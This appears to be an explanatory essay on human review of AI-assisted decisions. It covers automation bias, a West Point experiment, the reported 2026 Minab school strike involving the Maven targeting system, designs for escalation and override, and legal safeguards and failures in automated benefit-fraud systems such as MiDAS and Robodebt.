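Human approval works as a check only if the approver can notice a mistake and is willing to act on it. A commander can approve a target without thinking about it, and the escalation record will show only the approval. Kahn (2025) argues in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* that simply placing a person in front of a machine gives "a false sense of security". Witnesses at a September 2026 congressional hearing warned that human approval may not be enough to control AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

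One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it. Psychologists call it an error of commission when a person acts on a machine's wrong advice, as when an analyst accepts the label "weapons store" although the drone video shows people queuing with children. An error of omission occurs when a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm, as when an analyst never checks the date of an image because the software did not flag it. People can also reject correct machine advice, a tendency researchers call algorithm aversion.

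### An experiment with West Point cadets

In *What is Human in Judgment* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They tested the cadets in May 2025. The public group came from a 2022 survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, so it was not limited to Americans.

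Each person practised and then did ten rounds of the same task:

1. The participant had seven or ten seconds to judge whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from its wings, wing tips and tail, and recorded an answer.
2. In most rounds, advice then appeared from either an algorithm or a human analyst. The screen described the source as extensively tested or as still in testing.
3. The participant kept the first answer or changed it.

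The researchers made the advice right or wrong at random. Their main results come from the five easier rounds, in which a careful participant could check the advice against the picture.

| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to wrong advice, as a share of all easier rounds with an algorithm | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switched to wrong advice, as a share of rounds where the algorithm was wrong (model estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
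| Counted as rejecting correct advice, as a share of all easier rounds with an algorithm | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |

The percentages in the second row are more useful to a headquarters, because they show how often people switched from a right answer to the algorithm's wrong one. Even the cadets did this in about one in twelve of the rounds where the algorithm was wrong. The rate among people who began with the right answer must be higher, because these rounds include some where the participant had already made the same mistake as the algorithm.

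The figures on rejected advice are much less informative than they look. Each cadet had five easier rounds, and an algorithm gave the advice in about 44% of them, or roughly 520 in total. The paper's percentages for cadets are based on 516 rounds, so they seem to cover nearly every round with an algorithm, including those in which it agreed with the cadet. A cadet who identified the aircraft correctly, saw the algorithm agree and kept the answer would apparently count as having rejected correct advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the algorithm from confidence in one's own answer.

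The public's practice score of 52% is also a problem for the comparison. With two possible answers, that is barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The gap between the groups remained when the researchers adjusted for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI, but that adjustment may not fully remove the difference in skill.

Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the screen described the source as extensively tested, while the public hardly distinguished between tested and untested sources. Kahn and colleagues take this to mean that cadets match their trust to the evidence. Trusting a tested source more is sensible, but the label did not predict accuracy here because the advice was right or wrong at random. A command that tells its staff a system is "extensively tested" will probably increase their trust in it, even for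 kinds of targets the tests did not cover.

The researchers suggest that military education may explain the cadets' better results, but they don't claim to have proved it. The cadets also knew more about AI, took the survey three years later and were mostly men. They volunteered from a group of 529 who were invited, and earned a small bonus in their course for taking part. No lives depended on their answers, and older officers, who approve most strikes, might do better or worse.

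The experiment tested only errors of commission, because participants could not act without a prompt. Errors of omission may be the greater danger with software that is usually right. A review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation-bias errors when a system was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. To a reviewer who has approved 500 sound proposals in a row, checking the next one seems like wasted effort.

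More human intervention does not always make a system safer. In 1988 the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under stress, rejected the identification. Kahn also cites F/A-18 pilots, who are instructed in their manual to keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because the computer does better alone. A human check is most useful when the person can get evidence that the machine lacks.

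### How a school stayed on a target list

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US campaign against Iran, two US Tomahawk missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, in southern Iran. The Pentagon has not published the findings of its internal investigation. The fullest account of it is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, which is based on interviews with officials who took part and asked not to be named. Most of what follows therefore relies on anonymous accounts that outsiders cannot check.

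The death toll is also uncertain. That article gives more than 150 dead, at least 123 of them children. An earlier article, the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike*, gives nearly 200 dead, including an estimated 120 children. Amnesty International counted 156 dead, including 120 children, while Iranian state media reported at least 168 children and 14 teachers, according to Straight Arrow News. An 8 October letter from members of Congress, published by the Office of Rep. Jason Crow (2026), gives 175 dead, including 120 children. Apart from the Iranian state figure, the counts of children agree closely.

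The school stood on land that was once part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Straight Arrow News reports that satellite images from 2013 show one compound, and that by 2016 the school had a fence around it and a separate entrance. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls and play markings next to a soccer pitch. The US target record still described the building as a Revolutionary Guard naval facility.

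In 2019, a US intelligence analyst noticed the changes and wrote a remark about them. According to the Los Angeles Times, the analyst entered it in a digital tool with no link to the official targeting database. Staff reviewed the same building several more times over the following years, but nobody updated the database. The New York Times had earlier reported that the analyst told one other person, and that targeting officials were using seven-year-old imagery.

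The official database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and often relies on people to enter data by hand. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office found that it had "long-standing deficiencies". The Pentagon is years late in replacing it with a more automated system, MARS, and both are now in use. Targeting doctrine revised in April 2026, after the strike, still treats MIDB as the authoritative source for target lists and lists of places that forces must not strike.

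The analyst in 2019 spotted a mistake and commented on it, as an organisation would want, but the comment went where it could not change anything. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the intelligence tool sent it to someone who had to answer. A tool that lets people comment on a target can make them think they have reported a problem.

### The last days before the strike

In the final days of February, the administration demanded an overwhelming air assault, which left less time to settle the targets. In earlier wars, staff needed hours to list proposed targets and assess how they fitted an operation's aims. Before the attack on Iran, they used the Maven Smart System to do much of this work in minutes, according to people involved in the Pentagon's review. The school was entered in Maven under its old military label, and the system included it among the recommended targets for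 the first day.

According to Straight Arrow News, CNN reported that the Pentagon's targeting systems had marked some Iranian target records as outdated and in need of review. Three of CNN's sources said that senior commanders approved some strikes anyway. Two said that the commanders did so for "expediency" and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school. The Straight Arrow News article opens by saying that commanders disregarded warnings about the school site, but its more detailed passage refers only to some records in Iran. US officials neither confirmed nor denied CNN's account.

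It is also unclear how thoroughly anyone vetted the site, that is, checked the intelligence behind the target. The revised doctrine calls vetting an "optional process" that a commander may start once the target list is ready. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that skipping it for the first day of a new campaign would be "unthinkable". The Los Angeles Times article reports that Central Command vetted targets before the war, but that the investigation raised questions about whether leaders followed the procedures. Both may be true, because staff can vet a list without ordering a new image of every building on it, and a form marked "vetted" would not show whether they had ordered those images.

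No specialists in preventing civilian harm reviewed the site. Hegseth had cut these teams across the Pentagon by about 90%, and Central Command's team went from ten people to one, according to the Los Angeles Times investigation. Straight Arrow News, citing ProPublica, adds that the command later refilled a handful of the posts to help with the campaign. The officials who described the inquiry blamed the lack of review on both the cuts and a decision to leave the team out of planning. The team's reviews had become routine in recent years but were never required. A review would have mapped the civilians and civilian buildings nearby, though it might not have identified the school.

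Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence about a target, though officials did not know why staff expected this. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. People familiar with its contracts said that the government is primarily responsible for data quality, but that users often develop their own idea of what a tool does.

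If the officials are right, staff made an error of omission by taking the absence of an alert as a sign that the intelligence was sound, when Maven may never have checked it. This account is hard to reconcile with CNN's report that targeting systems did carry warnings. The databases may have held warnings that Maven's users did not see, or some staff may have seen them while others waited for an alert. The full investigation might show which explanation is right.

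### The unreleased investigation

Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, ordered the investigation in March and appointed an Air Force general from outside the command to lead it. The general submitted the findings in April, according to a person familiar with them. CNN also reported that the Pentagon had delayed a separate intelligence review of the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*.

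In June, senators tried to block Hegseth's travel funds until the Pentagon submitted the investigation (ABC News, *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report*, 2026). In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that Hegseth's advisers intended to withhold the report until after the midterms at the earliest. Draft defence bills in both chambers would force the Pentagon to release it. As of early December, the Pentagon does not appear to have done so.

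Until the Pentagon publishes the findings, other commands cannot use them to fix their own procedures. United Nations investigators have already found that the United States did not take every feasible step to confirm that it was attacking a military site, and that there were reasonable grounds to regard the strike as a war crime, according to the Los Angeles Times investigation. The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility. President Trump said in July that nobody may ever be able to say what happened.

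### People or software

Three weeks after the attack, Albergotti (2026) blamed people for it in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. His sources, including former military officials, believed the compound came from a list of fixed targets the US had compiled over decades. Intelligence staff had missed the changes in the satellite images or failed to add public information about the school to the database. An internet search could have revealed the school, and Reuters found it in Iranian business listings. Albergotti thought AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake because it can take in much more information.

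Albergotti is probably right that people created the wrong record, since the label was years old, but that does not explain why nobody corrected it in February. He wrote before officials described staff who relied too heavily on Maven, and his article quotes Jack Shanahan, the first director of Project Maven, on the risk of "short-circuiting critical human review". People can make a mistake and then fail to catch it because they trust the software that displays it.

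In *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, Shabibi (2026) argues that there is no evidence that Maven has reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. He describes a 2019 US raid in Syria during which Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The commander on the ground called in an attack that killed two men and maimed a third, who said that they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim. The software helped the military find the vehicle, but finding it did not show who was inside.

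Automatically comparing target records with public maps would be a much narrower use of AI, and it might well have flagged the school. Palantir has since added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies or reasons to disqualify it. A person familiar with the work told reporters that the function had already caught some anomalies but gave no figures, so its miss rate is unknown. It may also strengthen the expectation that reportedly misled staff in February, unless Maven clearly shows them what it has not checked.

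### Where an escalation path could have stopped the strike

| Stage | What reportedly happened | What an escalation path would have required |
|---|---|---|
| Remark in 2019 | The remark stayed in a separate tool | The remark opens a case, and the owner of the target record must decide it |
| Later reviews | Nobody updated the database | Each reviewer confirms the building's present use or escalates the doubt |
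| Building the target list | Systems marked some Iranian records as outdated | An outdated target stays off the strike list until an analyst checks a recent image |
| Vetting | Unclear how fully staff vetted the site | A named officer states which images and reports staff checked |
| Civilian-harm review | No specialist looked at the site | A specialist examines targets close to civilian buildings |
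| Final approval | Commanders approved some outdated records for speed | The commander overrides each warning separately and gives a reason |

The easiest time to correct the target record was in 2019, when the analyst had already found the mistake and the military had almost seven years to act on it. One message to the record's owner, with a deadline and a duty to answer, might have been enough. But this would have worked only because somebody happened to notice the changes, and other wrong records may have no remark pointing out the error.

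A rule about old records would have been more dependable because it doesn't depend on anyone suspecting that the target is a school. The software compares the date of the newest image with a limit, as the staff assistant's rule did for the walled compound. If the image is too old, the target stays off the strike list by default. In Minab, a recent image would have shown the separate entrance and perhaps the playground. An analyst could still have misread that image, but it would at least have shown the building as it was at the time.

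CNN's account suggests why a warning alone may not be enough. If commanders can keep a target despite a warning, they can dismiss the warning when they are in a hurry. With an escalation path, keeping the target would have taken more effort than dropping it, because it would have come off the list unless someone cleared it.

Nobody has published how many of the targets had outdated records. If 100 out of 1,000 did, and an analyst needed an hour to examine a recent image of each, the work would take 100 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 13 analysts. It would take longer if satellites had to collect new images first. Commanders could have postponed strikes on the targets still waiting for review, which would have done little harm when the target was a building that could not move. Postponement would be harder to accept for a headquarters or missile site that Iran could use in its response,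 and a senior commander might have had to choose between striking on an outdated record and leaving the site in use.

### What 1,000 targets in 24 hours implies

US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to the Los Angeles Times investigation, or about one every 86 seconds. Reviewers may have had longer than that for each target. Twenty teams working in parallel around the clock could have spent almost half an hour on each of 1,000 targets in one day, or nearly an hour and a half if they had three days. Much of the review also probably took place before the war, because most fixed targets were already on lists.

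The average is more worrying for people whose work is harder to divide. A commander who personally approved 1,000 targets in 12 hours would have about 43 seconds for each, without a break. In practice, a commander probably approves a list or delegates some of the approvals. In both cases, the person with the most authority may see only a name, a category and a recommendation. An entry labelled "Revolutionary Guard naval facility" would not have stood out on a list of similar sites.

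Maven also reduces the number of people who handle a target. Kahn and colleagues recount that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, with Maven and 20 people, performed about as well as a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that needed more than 2,000 support staff. Most of those staff were probably not checking whether a target was a school, but anyone who opens a file might know the area or question the target. A command that removes these people should decide who will now ask the questions they used to ask.

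Early reports on Lavender, an Israeli system that proposed suspected combatants as targets, described human reviews lasting seconds. Kahn and colleagues believe those reports were probably incorrect, and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence level commanders had chosen to accept. If so, giving reviewers more time would not have changed much, because they would have applied the same permissive standard. An investigator therefore has to examine the standard reviewers applied as well as how long they spent on each target.

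### A better order for the review

In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026), a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, proposes several changes to how people review targets found by AI. He presents the changes as opinion and reports no trial of them. He is most concerned about targets and explanations that the software filters out before a commander sees anything. Extra scepticism would not help with these, because a commander cannot question an alternative without seeing it.

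A command could combine his proposals with a rule on old records. For the walled compound, the review would then run as follows:

1. The analyst sees the newest image and all dated reports, without the staff assistant's proposal, and writes down what the compound seems to be.
2. The screen shows the evidence against a strike and lists what nobody has checked.
3. The assistant's proposal appears without its probability, and the analyst records a judgement on it.
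4. The probability appears, and the analyst accepts, rejects or escalates the proposal.
5. If a warning is still open, only the commander can override it, with a reason that applies to this target.

Having a person judge the evidence before seeing the system's output takes longer than pressing "approve", so it suits strikes on fixed targets and other grave decisions that can wait a few minutes. A benefits agency could use the same order before it stops someone's payments. The caseworker would look at the bank records and decide what a shared account suggests before she sees a fraud score.

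### Judging before the machine answers

Talbert would show the recommendation first and hide only the confidence score until the reviewer has recorded a judgement, because people tend to anchor on a number. The sequence above is stricter because it hides the recommendation too, and it leaves evidence of whether the assistant changed the reviewer's mind. Suppose the auditor plants 50 wrong recommendations among an analyst's cases. The analyst first identifies 40 of the sites correctly, then switches to the assistant's wrong answer in 10 of those 40. The analyst misses 20 in all, 10 by misreading the images and 10 by deferring to the assistant. Better images might help with the misreading, but the deference calls for a change in training or display.

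The West Point experiment is weak support for having reviewers record their own answer before seeing the machine's, because every participant did so and there was no group to compare them with. Some participants still abandoned correct answers after seeing the advice, so the practice does not fully prevent the problem. A fair test would use the same cases for all reviewers and randomly assign half to judge first and half to see the machine's answer immediately.

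A separate judgement can also be wrong if the evidence is poor. If an analyst in February 2026 had seen a seven-year-old image next to the words "naval facility", they might honestly have written "naval facility" without any help from Maven. By Albergotti's account, reviewers would have had little reason for doubt unless they compared older images with current ones. So the reviewer needs a current image and should not see the old label until later.

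Adding reviewers can also fail if they all rely on the same evidence. Talbert wants different people to find targets and to authorise strikes, but US practice usually separates the two already, and the published accounts of Minab describe a process with many stages. Suppose five reviewers each have an even chance of catching a wrong record. The chance that all five miss it is about 3% if they work from different evidence, but it may be close to 50%, about the same as with one reviewer, if they all read the same wrong label. A second reviewer should therefore get a different source, such as public maps or a new image.

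### Putting the contrary evidence first

People who see a confident conclusion often read the rest of the file as support for it. Showing them the evidence against it first gives them a reason to look further. For the school, that evidence would have included the analyst's remark, the age of the target record, the new wall and the business listings. A reviewer could have seen the record's age in the record itself, but apparently not the other three items, so a better screen would have needed links to their sources.

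The software also has to show which sources it checked. "No contrary evidence" could mean that it searched five databases and found nothing, or that it searched none. A better message would be "No conflict in the target database. Public maps, analysts' remarks and recent imagery not checked." An analyst who read that in February could not have assumed that Maven had accounted for outdated intelligence.

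Long explanations of an AI output can make human review less reliable. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which the designs that most reduced automation bias made people think critically and verify an output themselves. Explanations that were simplistic or demanding could increase misplaced trust, especially among people who knew little about AI. Three lines with dates and a link to each source would probably help a reviewer more than a page of the model's reasoning.

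If the software shows a trivial objection to every target, reviewers will soon skip objections out of habit, including the serious ones. The software should rank contrary evidence by how much it could change the decision, so that a report of children at the site always appears above a note about a misspelt place name. Auditors should check the ranking against past mistakes.

### Reasons for overrides

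People need to give a reason when they override a system, either by proceeding against a warning or by rejecting its recommendation, and also when they approve what it recommends. Talbert warns against a design in which approval takes one click and a challenge takes five. He proposes that the person authorising a strike state in one sentence why the target meets the criteria at that moment, and that the process stop if they cannot.

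A commander who had to explain each override in February would have had to write something about the school. "Needed for day one" explains the hurry but not what the building is. The form should therefore require newer evidence that addresses the warning. If the record is out of date, an acceptable answer might be "image of 24 February shows patrol boats and guards". Without such evidence, a higher commander should decide, or the target should be deferred.

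Officers must also give a separate reason for each target. Otherwise, an officer can select 100 outdated records and type one sentence for all of them. A higher commander should receive a daily count of overrides, since the reasons taken together may reveal a problem that no single one does. If officers mostly cite lack of time, the plan is too fast for the staff who must review it.

Reviewers under pressure will paste the same written reason into every form. Talbert acknowledges that they may comply only as a ritual and find ways around the rules. A written reason still gives an investigator something to compare with the facts, but it can prevent a bad strike only if writing it makes the reviewer think or if someone else reads it in time.

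### Limits on workload

A workload limit caps how many cases one person may review in a shift. Suppose a headquarters allows half an hour per target and at most 12 targets a shift, which leaves time for breaks and difficult cases. Reviewing 1,000 targets would take 84 shifts, or three days for 28 reviewers. If the commander wants them all reviewed in one day, the headquarters needs 84 reviewers or a shorter list.

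A limit on how many targets analysts review has to apply to the commander's plan too. If analysts stop after 12 targets but the rest go forward without review, the limit protects only the staff from overwork. Targets beyond the limit should stay off the strike list. The staff can review the most militarily important targets first, but should not quietly shorten the review of the rest.

Commanders have a serious objection to limiting reviewers' workload, because it could mean striking fewer targets at first. The plan for 28 February was to paralyse Iran's military before it could respond, and a smaller first wave might have left it with missiles to fire at US forces and nearby cities. The commander should decide which risk to accept, after being told plainly, "We can properly review 600 of these targets by the start of the operation." If the commander still orders strikes on all 1,000, the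 record should show who decided to strike 400 without a full review.

Caseload limits can also become an excuse for shallow work. An analyst with 12 cases can spend two minutes on each and rest for the remainder of the shift. A headquarters should test the limit by planting mistakes in the cases and measuring how many reviewers catch. If they catch 90% at 12 cases a shift and 60% at 30, that supports keeping the limit at 12. If they catch 60% at both, tiredness is not the main problem, and the staff probably need better evidence or a reason to believe that their objections will be taken seriously.

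## When the person affected contests a government decision

Reviewers who work from the same records can all miss a mistake that the person affected would notice. The benefits claimant in the earlier example knows that the second person is her mother, whose money she manages. If she objects, she escalates the case from outside the agency.

A claimant who contests a decision is in a weaker position than a caseworker who doubts it. The caseworker can open the file and knows which supervisor to ask. The claimant may not know that software flagged her, what it found or which office to call, and she may lose her income while she finds out. The agency therefore has to give her the information and time that its own staff already have. Her objection alone should be enough to start a review. If she first had to prove the mistake, the agency would never review mistakes that claimants couldn't prove.

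### The fraud flag from notice to correction

Suppose the software flags the shared account on Monday 2 November 2026 and a caseworker accepts the flag the same day. The statute entitles the claimant to two weeks' notice, so the agency cannot stop her payments before 16 November.

| Date | Step | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 2 November | Notice and reasons | The agency writes that it plans to stop her payments, and why |
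| 4 November | Objection and stay | She telephones, a clerk opens a case, and her payments continue until someone decides it |
| 5 November | Access to the data | The agency sends her the match and the records behind it |
| 9 November | Evidence | She sends the document that lets her receive her mother's payments |
| 11 November | Review | An officer who had no part in the first decision lifts the flag |
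| 12 November | Reasoned answer | The agency explains the result and confirms that her payments will continue |
| From 13 November | Correction | The programme owner looks for other carers flagged in the same way |

The notice could read: "Our software compared your claim with other records. It found that another person's payments go into your bank account, and we think you may be collecting two benefits. We plan to stop your payments on 16 November. If you look after someone else's money, call this number and your payments will continue while we check."

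By mentioning the software, the agency tells her that the accusation comes from a match between records and not, say, from a neighbour. A letter about "irregularities in your claim" would give her nothing to answer. The last sentence of the notice offers the most common innocent explanation. This may also tell a dishonest claimant what to say, but the agency can ask for the document. It can also keep some details of its detection methods secret and still tell her which fact it relies on.

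She needs to see the data because the mistake may be in a detail only she would recognise, such as a mistyped account number. Some of the data concern her mother, so the agency should send only what identifies the match, such as the last digits of the account number and the dates of the payments.

A stay delays the planned action while the agency considers the objection. It is usually appropriate when the agency proposes to stop someone's income. An exception is when someone has stolen a recipient's identity and redirected her benefit to another account, because holding the next payment protects her. The stay should last until the agency decides the case, and the agency should not be able to end it early because its own staff are slow.

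When someone contests a fraud flag, the reviewer must have the power to lift it. A call-centre worker who can only read the decision letter back to the person affected cannot review the decision. The reviewer should look at the fraud score last, to limit automation bias.

The agency's answer has to address what she said. "We have reviewed your case and the decision stands" would not tell her whether anyone had read the document. If the agency rejects her explanation, it should tell her what is missing and how to appeal to a tribunal outside the agency. If the agency accepts it, it has to remove the flag from every system that received it. It must also record the reason where the software can use it, or the next monthly comparison will flag her again.

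### What a claimant can demand under current rules

A claimant can insist on more or less of this depending on where she lives. US federal agencies follow M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees them. In the European Union, the main provision is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data. The United Kingdom had nearly the same article until the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced it on 5 February 2026.

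| | M-25-21 | GDPR Article 22 | UK Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | AI, but not software that only follows rules people wrote | Any automated processing of personal data | Any automated processing of personal data |
| If a person makes the final decision | Still applies if the AI output is a principal basis for it | Usually does not apply | Does not apply if the person's involvement is meaningful |
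| What the affected person can get | Timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate" | A right not to be subject to such decisions, with three exceptions | Information, a chance to comment, human intervention and a way to contest the decision |
| Outside these rules | National security systems, intelligence agencies, some pilots | National security; police work, which has its own EU law | Police and intelligence services, which have separate rules |

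OMB presumes that software for detecting benefit fraud is "high-impact" and so needs the safeguards, although an official can determine in writing that a particular use is not. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they had the safeguards in place, and they must stop using any high-impact system that lacks them. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement if meeting it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must renew each waiver every year, report it to OMB within 30 days and, where the law permits, publish a summary.

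A claimant cannot enforce these controls, because the memorandum creates no rights for the public. She would have to rely on the benefits statute or on the constitutional guarantee of due process. None of the seven safeguards requires the agency to tell her that AI was involved. The Federation of American Scientists considers the memorandum more flexible than the Biden administration's version but harder to implement consistently. Two agencies could well disagree about when an appeal is "appropriate".

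Article 22 looks stronger because it starts with a right not to be subject to a decision that software makes alone, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The three exceptions are for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. For contracts and consent, the article guarantees human intervention and a way to contest the result. A benefits agency will usually rely on the exception for decisions authorised by law. That law must contain suitable safeguards, but the article does not list them, so the claimant has to look in the national statute.

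The European Commission has proposed rewriting Article 22 in a package called the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that the proposal abandons the article's structure of a prohibition with limited exceptions. The member states' governments seem to have agreed with EDRi, which welcomed the apparent removal of that change from their text in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). A later draft of 21 May by the Council of the EU (2026) still starts from the individual's right. The governments settled their negotiating position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Talks with the European Parliament cannot start until Parliament has its own position (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*). The existing article applies until the two sides agree on a final text.

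The UK, by contrast, has relaxed its rules. Freshfields' *UK data reforms unpacked* explains that the old article largely prohibited decisions by software alone. An agency may now make most such decisions if it provides the four safeguards in the table. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as medical records, still need the person's explicit consent, or a basis in contract or law together with a substantial public interest. An automated refusal of a disability benefit would therefore face a stricter test than an automated match of bank accounts.

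The UK exceptions weaken human involvement differently for police and the intelligence services. Police can withhold the safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, but a person must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. For the intelligence services, a decision no longer counts as entirely automated if a human had an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it, even if that person never looked at the case.

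British agencies are still learning what the Act requires of them. The new rules do not apply to decisions made before 5 February, and the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK data regulator, began consulting on updated guidance on 31 March, according to Erskine-Fox in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. Kennedys' *The UK DUA Act's Reform Pillars* had forecast that guidance for the spring. A separate statutory procedure for complaints about personal data began on 19 June, according to Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect*. The claimant can use it to complain about how the agency used her data, but not to appeal the loss of her benefit.

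The EU and UK rules share a weakness in cases like the fraud flag, which software raised and a caseworker accepted. If she examined the bank records, the claimant has no rights under either provision and must use the ordinary benefits appeal. If she accepted the flag in ten seconds, the software arguably made the decision and the claimant has those rights, but he cannot know it because only the agency can see how long she spent on the file or how often she rejects a flag. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in 2023 by ruling that a credit agency's score was itself an automated decision if a lender drew strongly on it. The same reasoning might cover a fraud score, although the lender and the credit agency in that case were separate companies.

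M-25-21 avoids this problem because it can classify a system as high-impact whether or not a human oversees it. But it excludes software that only follows fixed rules, and such software has caused two of the best-documented failures in benefits administration. An agency would do better to give every claimant the same steps whenever software contributed to a decision against them. Canada's directive comes closer because it also covers software that only supports a decision.

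### Michigan's unemployment fraud system

Michigan's unemployment agency used MiDAS, a rule-based system rather than modern AI, to detect fraud and assess penalties. According to Government Technology, it operated without human backup from 1 October 2013 to 7 August 2015 and judged cases as old as 2007. Old cases were poorly suited to being handled by software alone. CSG, a consultancy, reported in September 2014 that they made up a third of the agency's workload and were more complicated, partly because their data came from an earlier system.

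The system flagged 53,633 cases as fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that 93% of the automated findings the state reviewed were wrong. Staff had some involvement in about 28,000 other findings. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives interim figures for 14,454 of these. The agency upheld 7,582 and overturned 6,872, an error rate of 47.5%.

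The error rate was therefore about half as high when staff were involved, but their involvement may not have caused all of the difference, since the cases that reached them may have been different from the start. Fraud findings that are wrong almost half the time are also a poor basis for penalties. In 72% of these reversals, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a quarter. Suppose someone earned $5,200 in the first four weeks of a 13-week quarter, then lost the job and claimed benefits. Averaging gives $400 for every week, so the person appears to have hidden $400 a week while unemployed. Staff who check the claim against the averaged figure will find the same false discrepancy as the software.

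The people accused could have exposed this mistake by producing their payslips, but many did not get the chance. Michigan's state auditor found that in 2014 the agency had failed to give them proper notice, so they could not appeal in time, according to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). To the agency, their silence could look like acceptance. Open Minds also reports that the agency's fraud findings were upheld in only 8% of appeals. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so this does not prove that 92% of all findings were wrong, but an agency that loses so many appeals has good reason to check the findings nobody appealed.

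The agency stopped letting the software decide fraud cases in August 2015. By May 2017 it had reviewed only about half of the findings with staff involvement, and it expected to finish by the end of July. Some people waited nearly two years for a review after the agency knew enough to change its practice.

### How Robodebt continued despite legal doubt

Australia made a similar mistake nationwide with Robodebt, which was also rule-based automation and not modern AI. From 2015, the Department of Human Services compared the income that people on benefits had reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. If the two differed and the person did not supply the details, software spread the annual income evenly over the year and calculated a debt. Wages earned before a job loss could therefore again look like income hidden after it.

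The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Its report shows that lawyers had doubted the scheme before it began:

| Year | Who doubted that averaging was lawful | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Lawyers in the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy | The proposal that went to ministers in 2015 stated that it needed no change in the law |
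| 2017 | A member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals | Human Services did not appeal against his rulings, but went on averaging in other cases |
| 2018 | An outside law firm, in draft advice | Social Services left the advice in draft |
| 2019 | The Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior legal advisers | The government stopped raising debts by averaging alone |

Competent reviewers considered the doubt each time and gave largely consistent answers. Before 2019, nobody had both the power to stop the scheme and a duty to answer the reviewers. The scheme could continue without a reply, so officials could avoid a decision by leaving advice in draft or not appealing a tribunal ruling. If averaging had stopped by default until a named official answered the 2014 advice in writing, the scheme's supporters would have had a reason to seek the Solicitor-General's opinion five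 years earlier.

The tribunal rulings corrected only one case at a time. Each person who won escaped a debt, but the department could accept the loss and apply the same method to the next person. Because the department did not appeal, those cases did not bring the question before a higher court. An agency that loses on a point affecting thousands of people should have to either appeal or apply the ruling to all of them.

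The scheme also moved work from the department to people on benefits. Staff could previously use legal powers to get pay records from employers. Under Robodebt, recipients had to find payslips themselves, sometimes for jobs they had left years before, and enter the figures online. Some had moved and never saw the letter. People who were ill, or whose former employer had closed, were therefore more likely to be given a debt based on averaged income, whether or not they owed anything. When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it said the government had made at least A$1.7 billion in unlawful claims against about 430,000 people.

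Michigan mainly failed to give people proper notice, whereas many Australians got a letter but could not do what the letter required. In the fraud-flag example, the agency should therefore first search its own files for the document about the mother's money. If it has to ask the claimant, it should accept other reasonable evidence, such as a bank statement showing that she paid her mother's bills.

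### One case, a sample or the whole rule

The claimant's objection has shown that the rule on shared accounts can wrongly flag a carer for fraud. Suppose the agency has already stopped payments to 5,000 people under the same rule, and the rule flags another 100 each week. The agency can review every case, check a sample or suspend the rule.

Reviewing all 5,000 cases at 30 minutes each would take 2,500 hours, or just over six weeks for ten reviewers. This is the only option that identifies everyone the rule has harmed, but the last of them would wait six weeks for their money. A random sample of 100 cases would take 50 hours, which the same reviewers could finish in a day. If 40 of the 100 were wrong, the true share would probably be between 30% and 50%, or 1,500 to 2,500 people. The agency could use the sample to estimate how often the rule is wrong, but it would identify only 40 of the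 people harmed.

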